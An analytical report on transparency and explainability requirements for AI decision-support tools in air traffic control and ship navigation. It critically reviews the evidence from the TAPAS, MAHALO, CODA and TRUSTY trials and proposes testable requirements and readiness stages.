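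This AI was also trained by reinforcement learning, but the display did not explain how it reached its decisions. One table listed the aircraft in each conflict, their altitudes, the separation they would lose, and when the conflict would start, reach its closest point and end. It also showed whether an earlier instruction had caused the conflict. A red bar showed severity, based on the shortfall in separation and how fast the aircraft were closing. A second table listed possible instructions for each aircraft, ranked by how likely they were to resolve the conflict. Controllers could hide any column.

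The trial of this tool took place several months after the first and also lasted three days. ENAIRE controllers who knew the airspace handled two sectors above Madrid, one at a time. The simulation used traffic from three days in June and July 2019, and a pseudo-pilot answered the controllers' calls. The AI had been trained on traffic in the Barcelona sectors, so the controllers saw how it performed in airspace that was new to it.

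The controllers understood the tool quickly and said they needed little or no further training. They found the alerts and proposed instructions very useful, but the separate map of the conflict superfluous because the radar screen already showed the same thing. Most said that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, given how little time they had. This opinion calls for some caution because the trial had no display with explanations for them to try. They also worked without the planning controller who normally supports the executive controller, so they probably had less time to read than they would at work.

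#### When the level 3 system malfunctioned

In every level 3 run that included a malfunction, the controller noticed it, took over and solved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues had expected this from well-trained controllers, and rightly do not treat it as proof that level 3 is safe. They do not report the number of runs, the time the controllers took or the form of the malfunction. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with controllers missing the malfunction in up to 26 per cent of such cases.

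The controllers argued that people who only monitor will lose their skill over the years and then be unable to take over in a complex situation. No three-day trial can reproduce that loss. The participants had been controlling traffic by hand until the week of the trial, so their success is weak evidence of how controllers would perform after monitoring a level 3 system for five years.

### Tracing each requirement to its evidence

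The table shows the main links between what happened in the trials and what the project concluded. The last column lists a suggested test that could show each requirement to be wrong.

| Finding | Requirement | Kind of evidence | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flow managers opened detailed explanations much less in operation than in training | Full detail for training, little by default in operation | Observed behaviour and stated preference | Log every explanation opened, with the complexity of the case |
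| They opened more detail when solutions were complex | A path from the summary down to a single flight | Observed behaviour and stated preference | Ask why a given flight is delayed, and score the answer |
| Operators valued seeing a solution's effects more than explanations | Predicted impact before acceptance | Stated preference | Compare decisions with and without the prediction, including some bad solutions |
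| Controllers preferred to see one solution first | One default solution, others on request | Stated preference | Put a wrong solution first in some runs |
| Controllers welcomed the move from a second screen to the radar screen | Conflict information on the radar screen | Stated preference after using both | Measure glances away from the radar, with the order balanced |
| Controllers feared losing their skills at level 3 | An alert when the system malfunctions, and training to take over | Stated concern; they coped in the malfunction runs | Plant silent and announced failures after long periods of monitoring |

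#### Detail for training, less in operation

This requirement has some of the best evidence, because observers saw people use the explanations less once they were working through a scenario. But there are no published counts, and the drop in use has several possible causes. The operators may have learned how the AI worked, run short of time, or lost interest once the novelty wore off. Hiding the detail would do no harm if they had learned how the AI worked, but operators who were short of time might still have needed the information in a shorter form.

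Kravaris and colleagues also report an exception to the general principle. When a solution was highly complex, the operators used the detailed explanations to find out why a situation had arisen. A designer who read only the principle might remove the explanations from the working display, and the operators would then lack them in the cases where they used them most. A better requirement would keep the detail off the main view but one click away.

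The project's other publications take different views. According to SESAR JU's *TAPAS*, a controller needs a deeper understanding of an AI's solutions than an operator whose work is not safety-critical. Yet in the trials, the flow managers had the elaborate explanations, and the controllers said they needed almost none. Both can be true if controllers need to understand the conflict thoroughly but can do so from the facts on the screen. Cordero's *Explainability and Trust* offers a way to reconcile the views, proposing that operators care more about trust than about explanations, but that explanations during certification and training help to build that trust. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require following operators from training into months of work, which nobody did with the TAPAS operators.

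Higher operator trust would be a poor transparency requirement, because a display could meet it by leading operators to accept bad advice.

#### From the summary to a single flight

The flow managers wanted to see totals first, such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected, broken down by sector because that is how they work today. They also wanted to trace a solution down to the individual flights it affected. The failure of partly applied solutions is a separate good reason to provide this detail, because a manager who drops three flights from a package needs to know which hotspots will return.

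The finding also supports a requirement about interaction more than display. The operators asked to choose some of the measures themselves, see the result, and have the AI handle the rest. If the tool only explained why a partial solution had failed, they would understand the problem but still have to solve it by hand.

#### The predicted impact

Valle and colleagues conclude that seeing a solution's impact before deciding seems more valuable than the explanations. They base this on operators' comments, but the AI's results on recorded traffic show why the operators might be right. On 8 July 2019, the delays actually imposed averaged 2.9 minutes per flight and left 81 hotspots in Spain. The AI's delays left about 5 hotspots but averaged 11.4 minutes per flight, and 54 minutes per delayed flight. A flow manager could fully understand why the AI chose each delay and still reject the whole set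 because it delays flights too much.

A predicted impact can itself be wrong, however. In a what-if display, the forecast of traffic after the delays assumes that everyone departs as planned. A trial should therefore include some solutions that have a poor impact despite a good prediction, and test whether anything on the screen helps the operator notice.

#### One solution first

The controllers' wish for a single default is understandable when they have little time, and designers can easily meet it, but doing so could cause harm. A controller who sees one instruction instead of three ranked ones has less reason to compare options and may simply accept it. In the trial, controllers tended to accept solutions they would not have chosen, as long as those solved the conflict. The published results do not show whether this was sensible flexibility or whether the controllers had stopped looking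 for better options.

The same controllers listed the few items they would want to see: the callsigns, the time to the conflict, the separation at the closest point, the best solution, and the point at which the aircraft should return to its planned route. The last item is easy to forget, but a turn that avoids a conflict leaves the aircraft on the wrong heading until somebody brings it back.

#### Information on the radar screen

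The conflict table was first on a second screen and later moved to the radar screen, so these controllers could compare two arrangements they had used. Their opinion therefore carries more weight than one about a display they had only imagined. Their reason, that looking away from the radar is undesirable in safety-critical work, is also clear. But the arrangement they preferred came second, when they had had more practice, and nobody has published how long they looked away with either one.

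#### Requirements for the algorithm

In some of their complaints, the controllers were asking for better advice rather than a better display. They wanted solutions to respect an aircraft's maximum altitude and to use a descent the flight was going to make anyway. Vouros and colleagues acknowledge that their model did not consider differences in what aircraft can do. Explaining an advisory that exceeds an aircraft's maximum altitude would at best help the controller reject it sooner. The requirement should instead be that the AI never propose a level the aircraft cannot reach, which a developer can test without controllers.

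The flow managers did not want the AI to favour any airline or country. Fairness of this kind calls for requirements on both the AI's behaviour and its display. Developers can limit how unevenly the AI spreads delays, and the display can show the average delay per airline so that a flow manager can see whether the limit holds.

### How much acceptance the trials found

In CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, project coordinator Cordero says that observation and feedback from the trials "indicated impressive user acceptance". The 2022 conference paper reports more specifically that flow managers thought level 3 feasible. Controllers thought levels 1 and 2 feasible for the conflict tool as tested but had mixed views on level 3, and Valle and colleagues ask for further research before anyone accepts it. Cordero's summary is fair for the lower levels,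 but a provider that read only the summary could wrongly conclude that controllers had approved an AI that issues instructions by itself.

CORDIS also mentions trainers and industry representatives among those who tested the simulations. Their opinions are useful, but they would not work with the tool every day, so a report on acceptance should separate their answers from the operators'.

The first trial could not establish whether explainability is key to developing trust, because it varied the level of automation and did not compare the same AI with and without explanations. Any trust the operators developed may have come from the solutions rather than the explanations. SESAR JU nevertheless announced after the trial that the results helped to confirm that explainability is a key element in developing trust.

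The project's periodic report on CORDIS says the team used expert judgement before and after the simulations, as well as "objective criteria verification". The conference paper reports on the people involved only through questionnaires, debriefings and observation, and it calls for more extensive indicators of human performance in future. The objective criteria were probably technical ones, such as the number of hotspots left. Kravaris and colleagues explain that the project was at too early a stage for performance metrics to be compulsory. That is a fair reason for not collecting them, but it leaves the transparency requirements without that evidence.

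The validation report and the final principles were to be separate documents. According to CORDIS, the principles combine the trial results with "analysis and expertise", so a principle may rest on a specialist's judgement even if it appears beside a trial finding. Combining sources in this way is common practice. The MAHALO and ARTIMATION guidelines also draw on experiments, controllers' feedback and workshops, according to Cocchioni and colleagues. A provider that wants to adopt such a principle should ask for the validation report and look for the number of participants, the questionnaire scores and the runs behind it. The two papers' accounts of the TAPAS trials include none of these details.

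### A template for a checkable requirement

The requirement "The system shall be transparent" cannot be tested, and "the user shall understand the solution" can be tested only once someone specifies how to measure understanding. The template below avoids this problem by putting the evidence, the requirement and the tests together. The example is based on the four controllers in the invented trial who measured distances by hand.

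| Part | What to write | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | What happened, to how many people, and whether the team observed it or heard about it | Four of 18 controllers were slower with explanations; in most replays of their slowest conflicts they measured the distance by hand (observed), and two said they wanted to check the figure (stated) |
| User and task | Who needs the information, and for which decision | Executive controller deciding whether to accept a turn |
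| Trigger | The event that makes the information appear | The AI issues or updates an advisory |
| Content | The exact items and units | Predicted closest distance between the two aircraft after the turn, in nautical miles, and the callsign and distance of the next nearest aircraft |
| Place and timing | Where and how soon | Next to the aircraft's label on the radar screen, within one second, without a click |
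| Exception | What to show when the information is missing or old | "No prediction" if the radar data are more than 15 seconds old |
| Test of the display | A check without operators | In 200 recorded advisories, every distance is within 0.1 miles of the simulator's own projection |
| Test with operators | The change in behaviour that would justify the requirement | Controllers measure by hand in at most one conflict in ten, and the results rule out a rise of 20 percentage points in wrong advisories accepted |

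A display can pass one test by showing the right distance every time and fail the other because controllers still measure the distance themselves. If that happens, the team may have misread the replays. The controllers may have measured because they did not believe the AI's figure, and printing it in a better place would not make them believe it.

The limit on wrong advisories exists because controllers can come to rely on a convenient number and skip a useful check. When they measure by hand, they sometimes notice that a third aircraft is in the way. If they stop measuring because of the new display, they will no longer notice such aircraft unless the display shows them.

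The row for exceptions is the easiest for teams to leave out. The TAPAS conflict tool received new data every 30 seconds, and an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers nearly 4 nautical miles in that time. A prediction can stay accurate for more than 30 seconds if no aircraft turns, but the controller needs to know when the prediction doesn't include the latest instruction.

Some requirements don't need the full procedure. If controllers prefer to hide a column, designers can make it optional, and little is lost if the preference changes. But a requirement that removes information, or affects whether the operator notices an error, should be based on observed behaviour before it becomes permanent. By this standard, TAPAS provides enough evidence to put conflict information on the radar screen, but the single default solution should stay provisional until a trial has included wrong solutions.

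### CODA's rules for handing over tasks

Requirements become stricter when the AI takes over a task instead of only advising on it. CODA, whose assistant offers to relieve busy controllers, has set out requirements for such takeovers. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) derive them from three workshops with a total of eight experienced instructors and a few students.

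The assistant may take on only routine tasks, such as changing a transponder code (the number that identifies an aircraft on radar). Whether an action qualifies depends on its purpose as well as its type. A speed change to smooth the flow of traffic may qualify, but only the controller may change an aircraft's speed to keep it apart from another.

The system has three modes. In Manual, the controller assigns every task. In Proactive-Light, the assistant proposes to take a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, the assistant gives notice and then takes the task unless the controller vetoes it. The display lists each task in its owner's column, either the controller's or the assistant's, and the controller can reclaim a task until the assistant starts carrying it out. Each handover comes with a short notice of what changed, which flight or task it affects, why now, what happens next,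 and what the controller can do about it. Further detail appears on request, as in the TAPAS principle.

Veyrié and colleagues list the workshop comments next to the requirement each one led to, so weakly supported requirements are easy to find. For example, the veto window was originally 5 seconds. The two controllers in the final workshop called this much too short and suggested 10 or 15 seconds, so the requirement became a longer or adjustable window. The paper states that the workshops produced requirements but did not validate them.

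The length of the veto window matters because Proactive-Strong, which treats silence as consent, switches on when demand is high and the controller has the least time to object. A trial could test the rule by having the assistant claim an unsuitable task while the controller is talking to a pilot, and counting how often the controller vetoes it in time with windows of 5, 10 and 15 seconds.

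## Testing whether more transparency helps

CODA's longer veto window and TAPAS's single default solution both came from what controllers said they wanted. To find out whether such a requirement helps, a team has to turn it into a hypothesis, a prediction that the results could contradict. Suppose the requirement is that the radar screen shows how close two aircraft will pass after a proposed turn. The obvious hypothesis is that controllers will accept more advisories when they can see this figure. But a controller who learns that the aircraft will pass closer than they like has a good reason to change the advisory. A better hypothesis allows for this:

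*Compared with the same display without the figure, controllers who would have left a different distance will change the advisory more often, and controllers who would have left about the same distance will change it less often.*

Testing the effect of the figure requires two displays that differ only in whether they show it, and a record of the distance each controller leaves between aircraft when working without the AI. MAHALO had this record, but its most transparent display included the figure in a longer text explanation, so the effect of the figure alone remains unknown. The project also began with the simpler hypothesis that controllers would respond more favourably to more transparent advisories.

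### MAHALO's nine conditions

In a first session, each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand, working through six scenarios six times each. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers worked 18 runs with an AI. A software agent did the routine work, such as accepting aircraft and clearing them to climb. It also detected the conflict and proposed a turn for one of the two aircraft, and the controller had to respond.

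Westin and colleagues varied the source of the advisory to produce three degrees of strategic conformance:

- Personal advisories imitated the controller's own solutions from the first session.
- Group advisories came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions.
- Optimal advisories came from an algorithm that used no controller data and learned to prevent losses of separation with little deviation from the planned route.

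They also varied the display, with each level of transparency adding to the one before:

- Low transparency was a line showing the advised heading.
- Medium transparency added a diagram of the possible headings and speeds, with the headings that would cause a conflict in red.
- High transparency added a text explanation, which included the distance the turn aimed for.

Each controller worked with all nine combinations once in each of two scenarios, one with aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees. The order varied according to a Latin square.

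The main paper reports 34 controllers, of whom it analyses 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, while the later guidelines report 36. This is probably because 36 controllers completed the first session and 34 of them returned for the second. The training data also suggest a total of 36. The Italian group model was trained on 720 solutions and the Swedish one on 1,296, including the Italian ones. With 36 conflicts per controller, that is 20 Italian and 16 Swedish controllers.

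| Measure | How the team recorded it |
| --- | --- |
| Acceptance | Whether the controller accepted the turn as given, nudged the heading, turned the aircraft the other way or changed its altitude instead; in Sweden, also whether the controller rejected the advisory |
| Agreement | Rating from 0 to 100 |
| Similarity | Rating from 1 to 6 of "The system solved the conflict the same way I would have" |
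| Understanding | Rating from 1 to 6 of "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" |
| Workload | Rating from 0 to 100 at the end of the run |
| Response time | Seconds from the advisory to the controller's response |
| Change in distance | Miles between the separation the advisory aimed for and the one the controller achieved |

Acceptance at the two sites is not comparable because only the Swedish controllers had a reject button, so the acceptance scales differ. An Italian controller who wanted to turn the other aircraft still had to use the one the AI had chosen in some way.

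### What the displays and the advisories changed

Transparency had no significant main effect in either country. The type of advisory often did, but controllers favoured different types in different scenarios.

| | Italy, 68° | Italy, 134° | Sweden, 68° | Sweden, 134° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance the optimal advisory aimed for | 6.6 miles | 7.7 miles | 10.7 miles | 10.5 miles |
| Rated most similar to own solution | Optimal | No significant difference | Personal and optimal | Personal and group |
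| Highest agreement | Optimal | Depended on the display | Personal and optimal | Personal and group |
| Smallest change in distance | Optimal | No significant difference | Personal | Personal and group |

In the first Italian scenario, controllers changed the distance by an average of 0.54 miles after optimal advisories, 1.52 after group advisories and 1.62 after personal ones. In the same scenario in Sweden, the order was reversed, with averages of 2.02, 1.45 and 0.70 miles, although no two of these differed significantly. The Swedish controllers nevertheless agreed more with the optimal advisories than with the group ones, so people can agree with an advisory in general and still want a different distance.

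The optimal advisories differed between the two countries. In Italy, 20 seconds into the scenario, the algorithm proposed a turn of about 15 degrees. In Sweden it waited at least 96 seconds and aimed for a much wider gap. Any difference between Italian and Swedish controllers may simply reflect the different advice they received.

The absence of a main effect of transparency is weaker evidence than it looks. With 18 people, a comparison of two displays has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true standardised difference only if it is about 0.7 or larger, and with 14 people the threshold rises to about 0.8. The simulator also had a tool like VERA, so controllers could probably look up the distance between the aircraft even on the plainest display. The same two conflicts appeared nine times each, so controllers who recognised them needed an explanation less and less.

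The paper doesn't test the effect of transparency separately for acceptance, similarity or understanding. It uses Friedman's test, which ranks each controller's responses across all nine combinations of advisory and display and checks whether any of the nine differ. A significant result could come from the type of advisory, the display or both. The follow-up comparisons the paper reports are all between types of advisory on the same display. To isolate transparency, an analyst could average each controller's ratings over the three types of advisory and then compare the three displays. The finding of no main effect covers agreement, workload, response time and change in distance, but not understanding, which a more transparent display should improve first.

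Understanding had little room to improve, since a controller needs little help to see why a 15-degree turn would separate two aircraft. In the second Swedish scenario, the middle half of the ratings for personal advisories lay between 5 and 6 out of 6 on every display, including the one with only a line.

### When transparency lowers acceptance

Westin and colleagues then split the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how closely the distances they had left in the first session matched the distance the optimal advisory aimed for. As transparency increased, the controllers with the closer match responded about as favourably as before, or more so. The others tended to accept the advisories less often, agree with them less and make larger changes.

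A display should do that if it tells people something true that they didn't know. Suppose an advisory aims for 7 miles, and nine of 18 controllers usually leave about 7 miles while the other nine usually leave about 10. The percentages below are invented.

| Advisories accepted as given | Controllers who leave 7 miles | Controllers who leave 10 miles | All 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line only | 70% | 70% | 70% |
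| Line and distance | 90% | 40% | 65% |

When the display shows only a line, both groups must guess how close the aircraft will pass, and they accept equally often. When it also shows the distance, the first group accepts more readily and the second group adds a few degrees to the turn. Overall acceptance falls by 5 percentage points, so the display would fail a criterion that acceptance must not drop. This result depends on which controllers volunteered. With 12 of the first kind and six of the second, acceptance would have risen to 73 per cent and the display would have passed.

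The extra information may instead have confused the second group. The direction of the changes can distinguish the two explanations. Informed controllers should move the aircraft towards the distance they usually leave, while confused controllers' changes should have no consistent direction. MAHALO's second Swedish scenario fits the first pattern. The optimal advisory aimed for 10.5 miles, and both groups reduced the distance on the most transparent display. The group whose usual distance differed from 10.5 miles by at least 2.9 miles reduced it by a median of 3.24 miles. If they usually left less than the advisory, as the direction of their changes suggests, they ended up close to their usual distance. But they made similar changes on the less transparent displays, so the text explanation may have added little.

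The controllers weren't necessarily right to change the advisory. Widening a safe gap from 7 miles to 10 makes an aircraft fly further, and a provider may reasonably want its controllers to accept 7. It would then need to persuade them that 7 miles is enough, or let them set the target within limits, an option Westin and colleagues suggest researching. Controllers would accept more advisories if the distance were hidden, but only because they wouldn't know what gap they were accepting.

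The CORDIS summary of MAHALO describes the same difficulty. Transparency should make controllers more likely to accept good advice and less likely to accept poor advice. Westin and colleagues add that this is hard to apply when the best solution depends partly on who is controlling the traffic. The summary also warns that an advisory can influence a controller's own thinking. MAHALO's AI always turned one aircraft, but some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. They may accept the single turn because it works and is already on the screen, and the log will record this as agreement.

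#### What to measure instead of acceptance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability in terms of the information a person receives about how an AI produces its results. According to *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), this information must be understandable, reliable and relevant, with suitable detail and timing. The definition doesn't require the person to accept anything. Procter and colleagues similarly conclude that transparency lets controllers decide whether an agent deserves their trust.

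One alternative is to record operators' decisions before and after the advice, and count how often they switch to correct advice and how often they keep their own decision when the advice is wrong. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), an experiment on drone supervision, measured both. If a display makes operators follow both correct and wrong advice more often, it is making them more compliant, which measuring acceptance alone would not reveal.

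These measures need cases with a right answer. Intrusion detection provides them, but most conflicts between aircraft have several good solutions. For sound advisories, the invented trial could instead ask a factual question. As soon as the controller responds, the simulation pauses, the screen goes blank and the controller estimates how close the two aircraft will now pass. A controller who accepts a turn that leaves 7 miles and answers "7" has made an informed choice, as has one who changes the turn to leave 10 miles and answers "10". One who accepts the original turn but answers "10" has not. The provider could require a median error of at most 1 mile. MAHALO already paused at this moment for its ratings, so the question would have added a few seconds per run.

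### How far the data support personalisation

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an AI adviser more acceptable and easier to work with. The type of advisory clearly mattered. Eight of the 16 tests of strategic conformance were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. These tests covered the four measures on which the paper tests the factors separately, each in two scenarios at two sites.

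It is much less certain that personalisation was the reason. The team had planned to train a separate network for each controller, but none of the controllers had supplied enough data. Instead, the team built the personal advisories by hand from patterns in the six times each controller had solved the same conflict. A few controllers solved it the same way every time, but most varied the aircraft they turned, the direction or the distance. If a controller turned the first aircraft four times and the second twice, even the best personal advisory will look wrong to that controller about a third of the time.

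The similarity ratings confirm the problem. In the first Italian scenario, controllers rated the personal advisories as less like their own solutions than the optimal ones, which used none of their data. The result from that scenario is not evidence against personalisation, because the advisories labelled personal were not actually personal.

The similarity ratings may be a better guide than the labels. In each of the three scenarios with clear differences, controllers agreed most with the advisories they rated as most similar to their own solutions. This pattern is far more regular than the one based on the labels, and it supports the idea behind strategic conformance. However, controllers rated agreement and similarity in the same pause, so a general liking for an advisory could have raised both ratings. The advisories also differed in timing, so controllers may have liked the early Italian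 ones because they left more time to act.

Better evidence comes from an earlier project, MUFASA, which Westin and colleagues summarise. In it, 16 controllers saw replays of their own earlier solutions, disguised as the AI's advice. They accepted these more often than other advisories, agreed with them more and responded faster. A replay is certain to match something the controller once did, so MUFASA avoided the weakness of MAHALO's personal models. But the replays were perfect copies, which no real system could supply for new traffic.

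The comparisons between the two groups of controllers need the most caution. Seven measures, three displays, two scenarios and two sites make 84 tests, of which about four would be significant by chance. The paper reports 11 significant results. In ten of these, the controllers whose usual distance was closer to the advisory's responded more favourably, and six of the ten were on the most transparent display. The consistent direction is encouraging, but after a strict correction for 84 tests, the only significant result would be the difference in how much the Italian controllers changed the distance in the 134-degree scenario.

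The split is also crude. In that scenario, controllers within 1.0 mile of the advisory's distance counted as close, and those more than 1.1 miles away counted as far. The paper compares the groups on each display separately and doesn't test whether the gap between them grows with transparency. A new trial could use each controller's deviation in miles and test whether it predicts larger changes when the display shows the distance. The idea that transparency exposes disagreement is plausible and fits the MAHALO data, but the study was not a strong test of it.

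### Guidelines from MAHALO and ARTIMATION

The two projects turned their results into 20 joint guidelines, which Cocchioni and colleagues published in 2023 without claiming experimental support for all of them. The table covers the guidelines that matter most for transparency and personalisation.

| Guideline, in short | Evidence from the two projects | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect a large amount of data over a long period | Six solutions per conflict were too few to train personal models | Good |
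| Allow for controllers' different preferences | Controllers differed in the distance they left, though most also varied from one attempt to the next | Good |
| Personalise the separation distance | Controllers whose distance was close to the advisory's mostly responded more favourably, in an exploratory analysis | Partial |
| More transparency may not bring more acceptance or agreement | No rise in agreement in MAHALO; ARTIMATION's experts preferred the plain display | Good |
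| More transparency improves understanding | No separate test in MAHALO; no rise in ARTIMATION's expert ratings | None |
| Personalised systems may need less transparency | One significant interaction in 16 tests | Weak |
| Concentrate transparency where operator and AI differ | Fits the group pattern in MAHALO, but no direct test | Plausible |
| Use transparency for tasks without time pressure | Controllers' opinions; neither project varied the time available | Opinion only |

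The sixth guideline depends on the claim that transparency and conformance interact, but the interaction was significant only for agreement in the second Italian scenario. Even with no real interaction, the chance of at least one result that strong in 16 independent tests is about one in six. The direction was also puzzling, because the theory predicted that transparency would help most with advice unlike the controller's own, but agreement rose with transparency for group advisories and fell for both personal and optimal ones.

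Some claims changed between publications. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, an earlier set of guidelines based on MAHALO alone, say MAHALO and MUFASA showed that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The joint version attributes this finding to MAHALO and ARTIMATION, but ARTIMATION compared displays and did not personalise its solutions. The earlier set also states that advisories modelled on the group have no added benefit for acceptance or agreement, a guideline the joint version omits. But in the second Swedish scenario, controllers agreed with these advisories significantly more than with the optimal ones.

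The earlier paper's strongest claim, made in its discussion, is that transparency isn't required as long as the system is doing the right thing. MAHALO could not establish this, because the paper describes no planned errors. An operator on duty also has no independent way to know whether the system is doing the right thing, and needs some information to find out. The paper uses "doing the right thing" to describe advice that matches the controller's style, which is not the same as correct advice. An AI that copies a controller faithfully will also copy the controller's mistakes, and the controller is least likely to notice those.

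Research outside the two projects gives some support to the advice to concentrate transparency on disagreements. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about an imagined AI that proposed a turn for one aircraft and a change of altitude for another. The controllers were less likely to want an explanation when the advice matched their own assessment. All eight wanted one for writing reports, and seven wanted one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. A provider could meet those needs with a stored record that controllers open after the traffic has gone, keeping the radar screen clear. But these are preferences about a system nobody had used, and a controller and an AI can agree and both be wrong.

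The team presented the guidelines to EASA experts to help improve the agency's framework for trustworthy AI. According to Cocchioni and colleagues, the guidelines gave more detail on what explainability means for operators at work, as opposed to developers. EASA's guidance now separates operational from development explainability. Cocchioni and colleagues don't say that the presentation led to this change or that EASA adopted any of the guidelines, so providers have no basis here for citing them as regulatory requirements. Another European project, HAIKU, applied the guidelines to a digital assistant for managing air traffic over cities. The researchers describe this as an attempt to validate the guidelines more widely, but it can show only that designers are able to follow them. Testing whether the guidelines help would require comparing the assistant with one designed without them.

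### TRUSTY and the remote tower

The European project TRUSTY studied the same question in remote towers, where controllers watch runways through cameras, sometimes at more than one airport. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes a March 2025 trial with 17 expert controllers. They controlled simulated traffic at Toulouse-Blagnac by radio while remotely supervising the small aerodrome of Muret-Lherm. At Muret, an AI detected events from video and sound, and the controllers could not talk to the pilots directly.

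In *A Multimodal Approach for Enhancing Decision Support in Remote Digital Tower*, Ahmed, Barua and colleagues describe how the AI draws a red box round an object it classifies as dangerous, such as a vehicle on the runway or an aircraft that has stopped there for too long, and a green box round a harmless one. It also transcribes pilots' radio messages, classifies them as high or low risk and highlights the words that influenced the classification, such as "wind" and "shear". The design is sparse because controllers in the project's workshops asked for explanations without too much information.

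The highlighted words could mislead controllers. If the software transcribes a harmless word as "shear" and highlights it, the error looks like evidence of risk. In the developers' tests, about a quarter of the transcribed words were wrong. The risk classifier was right on six of eight test messages and missed one of the high-risk ones, but with so few messages, its true accuracy could be anywhere between 35 and 97 per cent. A useful trial would include messages with such transcription errors and check whether controllers notice them, for example by letting half of the controllers replay the recording.

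ENAC states that the experiment studied the interaction between people and AI, not controllers' performance. That suits an early project, but it limits what we can learn about transparency from the trial. The trial was meant to assess how transparency and explainability can foster trust, but controllers should trust a classifier less if it misses dangerous messages. Counting the events that controllers noticed at Muret, with and without the AI's help, would show whether any trust was deserved. ENAC's announcement gives no results. The project has since produced a validation report, listed in CORDIS's *Project Results*, and in April 2026 its partner Deep Blue released a *Situational Awareness Data* file, so the evidence is no longer limited to trust.

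TRUSTY's longer-term plan would make the effect of transparency harder to test. CORDIS describes a system that estimates workload, stress and acceptance from brain activity and skin conductance, and adjusts the amount of explanation to match. If the display shows less when the controller is busy, sparse displays will coincide with heavy traffic, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the poorer performance to the display. The team would have to compare the adaptive display with fixed ones in the same traffic, and log what was on the screen at every moment.

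### Ships and unmanned vehicles

The most favourable results for transparency come from shipping. Before designing displays for the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe reviewed 17 articles, then observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when avoiding a collision. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) sorted those needs into layers: what the system perceives, how it reasons, what it decides and what it plans to do. Five navigators helped to refine the displays in workshops.

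In the final experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 navigators in 16 traffic situations with four levels of transparency. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. It also maintained their comprehension of the system's reasoning in complex traffic, which otherwise reduced it. But they took longer to grasp the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers advise care in applying transparency to time-critical work.

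This result and MAHALO's appear to conflict because the two experiments measured different things. A display can give people more information without making them more willing to accept it. The navigators had to interpret what an autonomous system was showing them, and their score depended on how well they did so. MAHALO's controllers had to act on advice, and most of its measures recorded how they received it.

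The navigators' gain in awareness is also partly built into the test, because someone who can read the system's reasoning on the screen will answer questions about it better than someone who has to infer it. It is still useful to know that they could absorb the extra layers in heavy traffic without feeling more loaded. Van de Merwe (2023) notes in a presentation that Mercado and colleagues, who studied the supervision of unmanned vehicles, set this as the goal of transparency in 2016, saying that operators should keep a proper awareness of the system without becoming overloaded. This is a much better pass criterion than acceptance, provided that the trial adds a limit on reading time. An extra five seconds may hardly matter to a navigator with several minutes to spare, but a controller could have three other aircraft waiting for instructions.

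A later ship experiment was less encouraging. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) found that participants preferred the transparency layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and participants tended towards passive decisions. People who can see that the system has a plan may be more inclined to let it proceed, which could be sensible during routine supervision but could lead to a collision if the plan is faulty.

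Separating the two requires an aid that is sometimes wrong. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) used a highly reliable but imperfect aid in a simple ship-avoidance task. Some of its recommendations came with a confidence figure that reflected how difficult the situation was, which gave people a good reason to follow some recommendations less readily than others. The invented trial could show the AI's confidence in half of its short runs with planned errors. If the figure helps, controllers should change or reject more of the low-confidence advisories, and overall acceptance may well go down.

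## Judging how ready the concept is

Suppose that in the invented trial, explanations save 6 seconds, workload stays within the limit, and all 18 controllers reject the wrong turn in the surprise run. The provider still has to choose between another simulator trial, a test beside live traffic and a supervised start in one sector. The choice depends on how much of the concept has been shown to work, including the algorithm, the division of tasks, the procedures and the training as well as the display.

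### The readiness scale and the European stages

NASA devised technology readiness levels in the 1970s to compare the maturity of space technologies. European air traffic projects use the nine-level version together with the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM), the third version of which EUROCONTROL published in 2010. E-OCVM divides the life of a concept into eight stages, from V0, where somebody identifies a need, to V7, where the system goes out of service. Its detailed guidance covers V1 to V3. At the end of each stage, the people in charge use the evidence to decide whether to go on, repeat the stage or stop.

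| TRL | Meaning | E-OCVM stage | Evidence for the invented conflict tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic principles observed | V0, needs | Controllers resolve some conflicts late, and a model can learn sensible turns from recorded traffic |
| 2 | Concept formulated | V1, scope | A description of who does what, the expected benefit, and first reactions to a mock-up |
| 3–4 | Proof of concept, then validation in the laboratory | V2, feasibility | Trials that compare displays against pass criteria and include planned failures |
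| 5–6 | Validation, then demonstration, in a relevant environment | V3, pre-industrial development and integration | A near-final prototype connected to the real control system, with draft procedures and a draft safety case |
| 7–8 | Prototype demonstrated in operation, then a complete and qualified system | V4, industrialisation | Supervised live use and formal approval |
| 9 | Proven in operation | V5 and V6, deployment and operation | Monitored everyday use |

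The V phases and TRLs match only roughly. SESAR usually equates the end of V1 with TRL 2, the end of V2 with TRL 4 and the end of V3 with TRL 6. The invented trial belongs in V2, so even a fully successful result would support TRL 4 at most.

E-OCVM also sorts evidence into "cases", including a safety case, a human factors case and a business case. The invented trial would contribute a lot to the human factors case but very little to the safety case.

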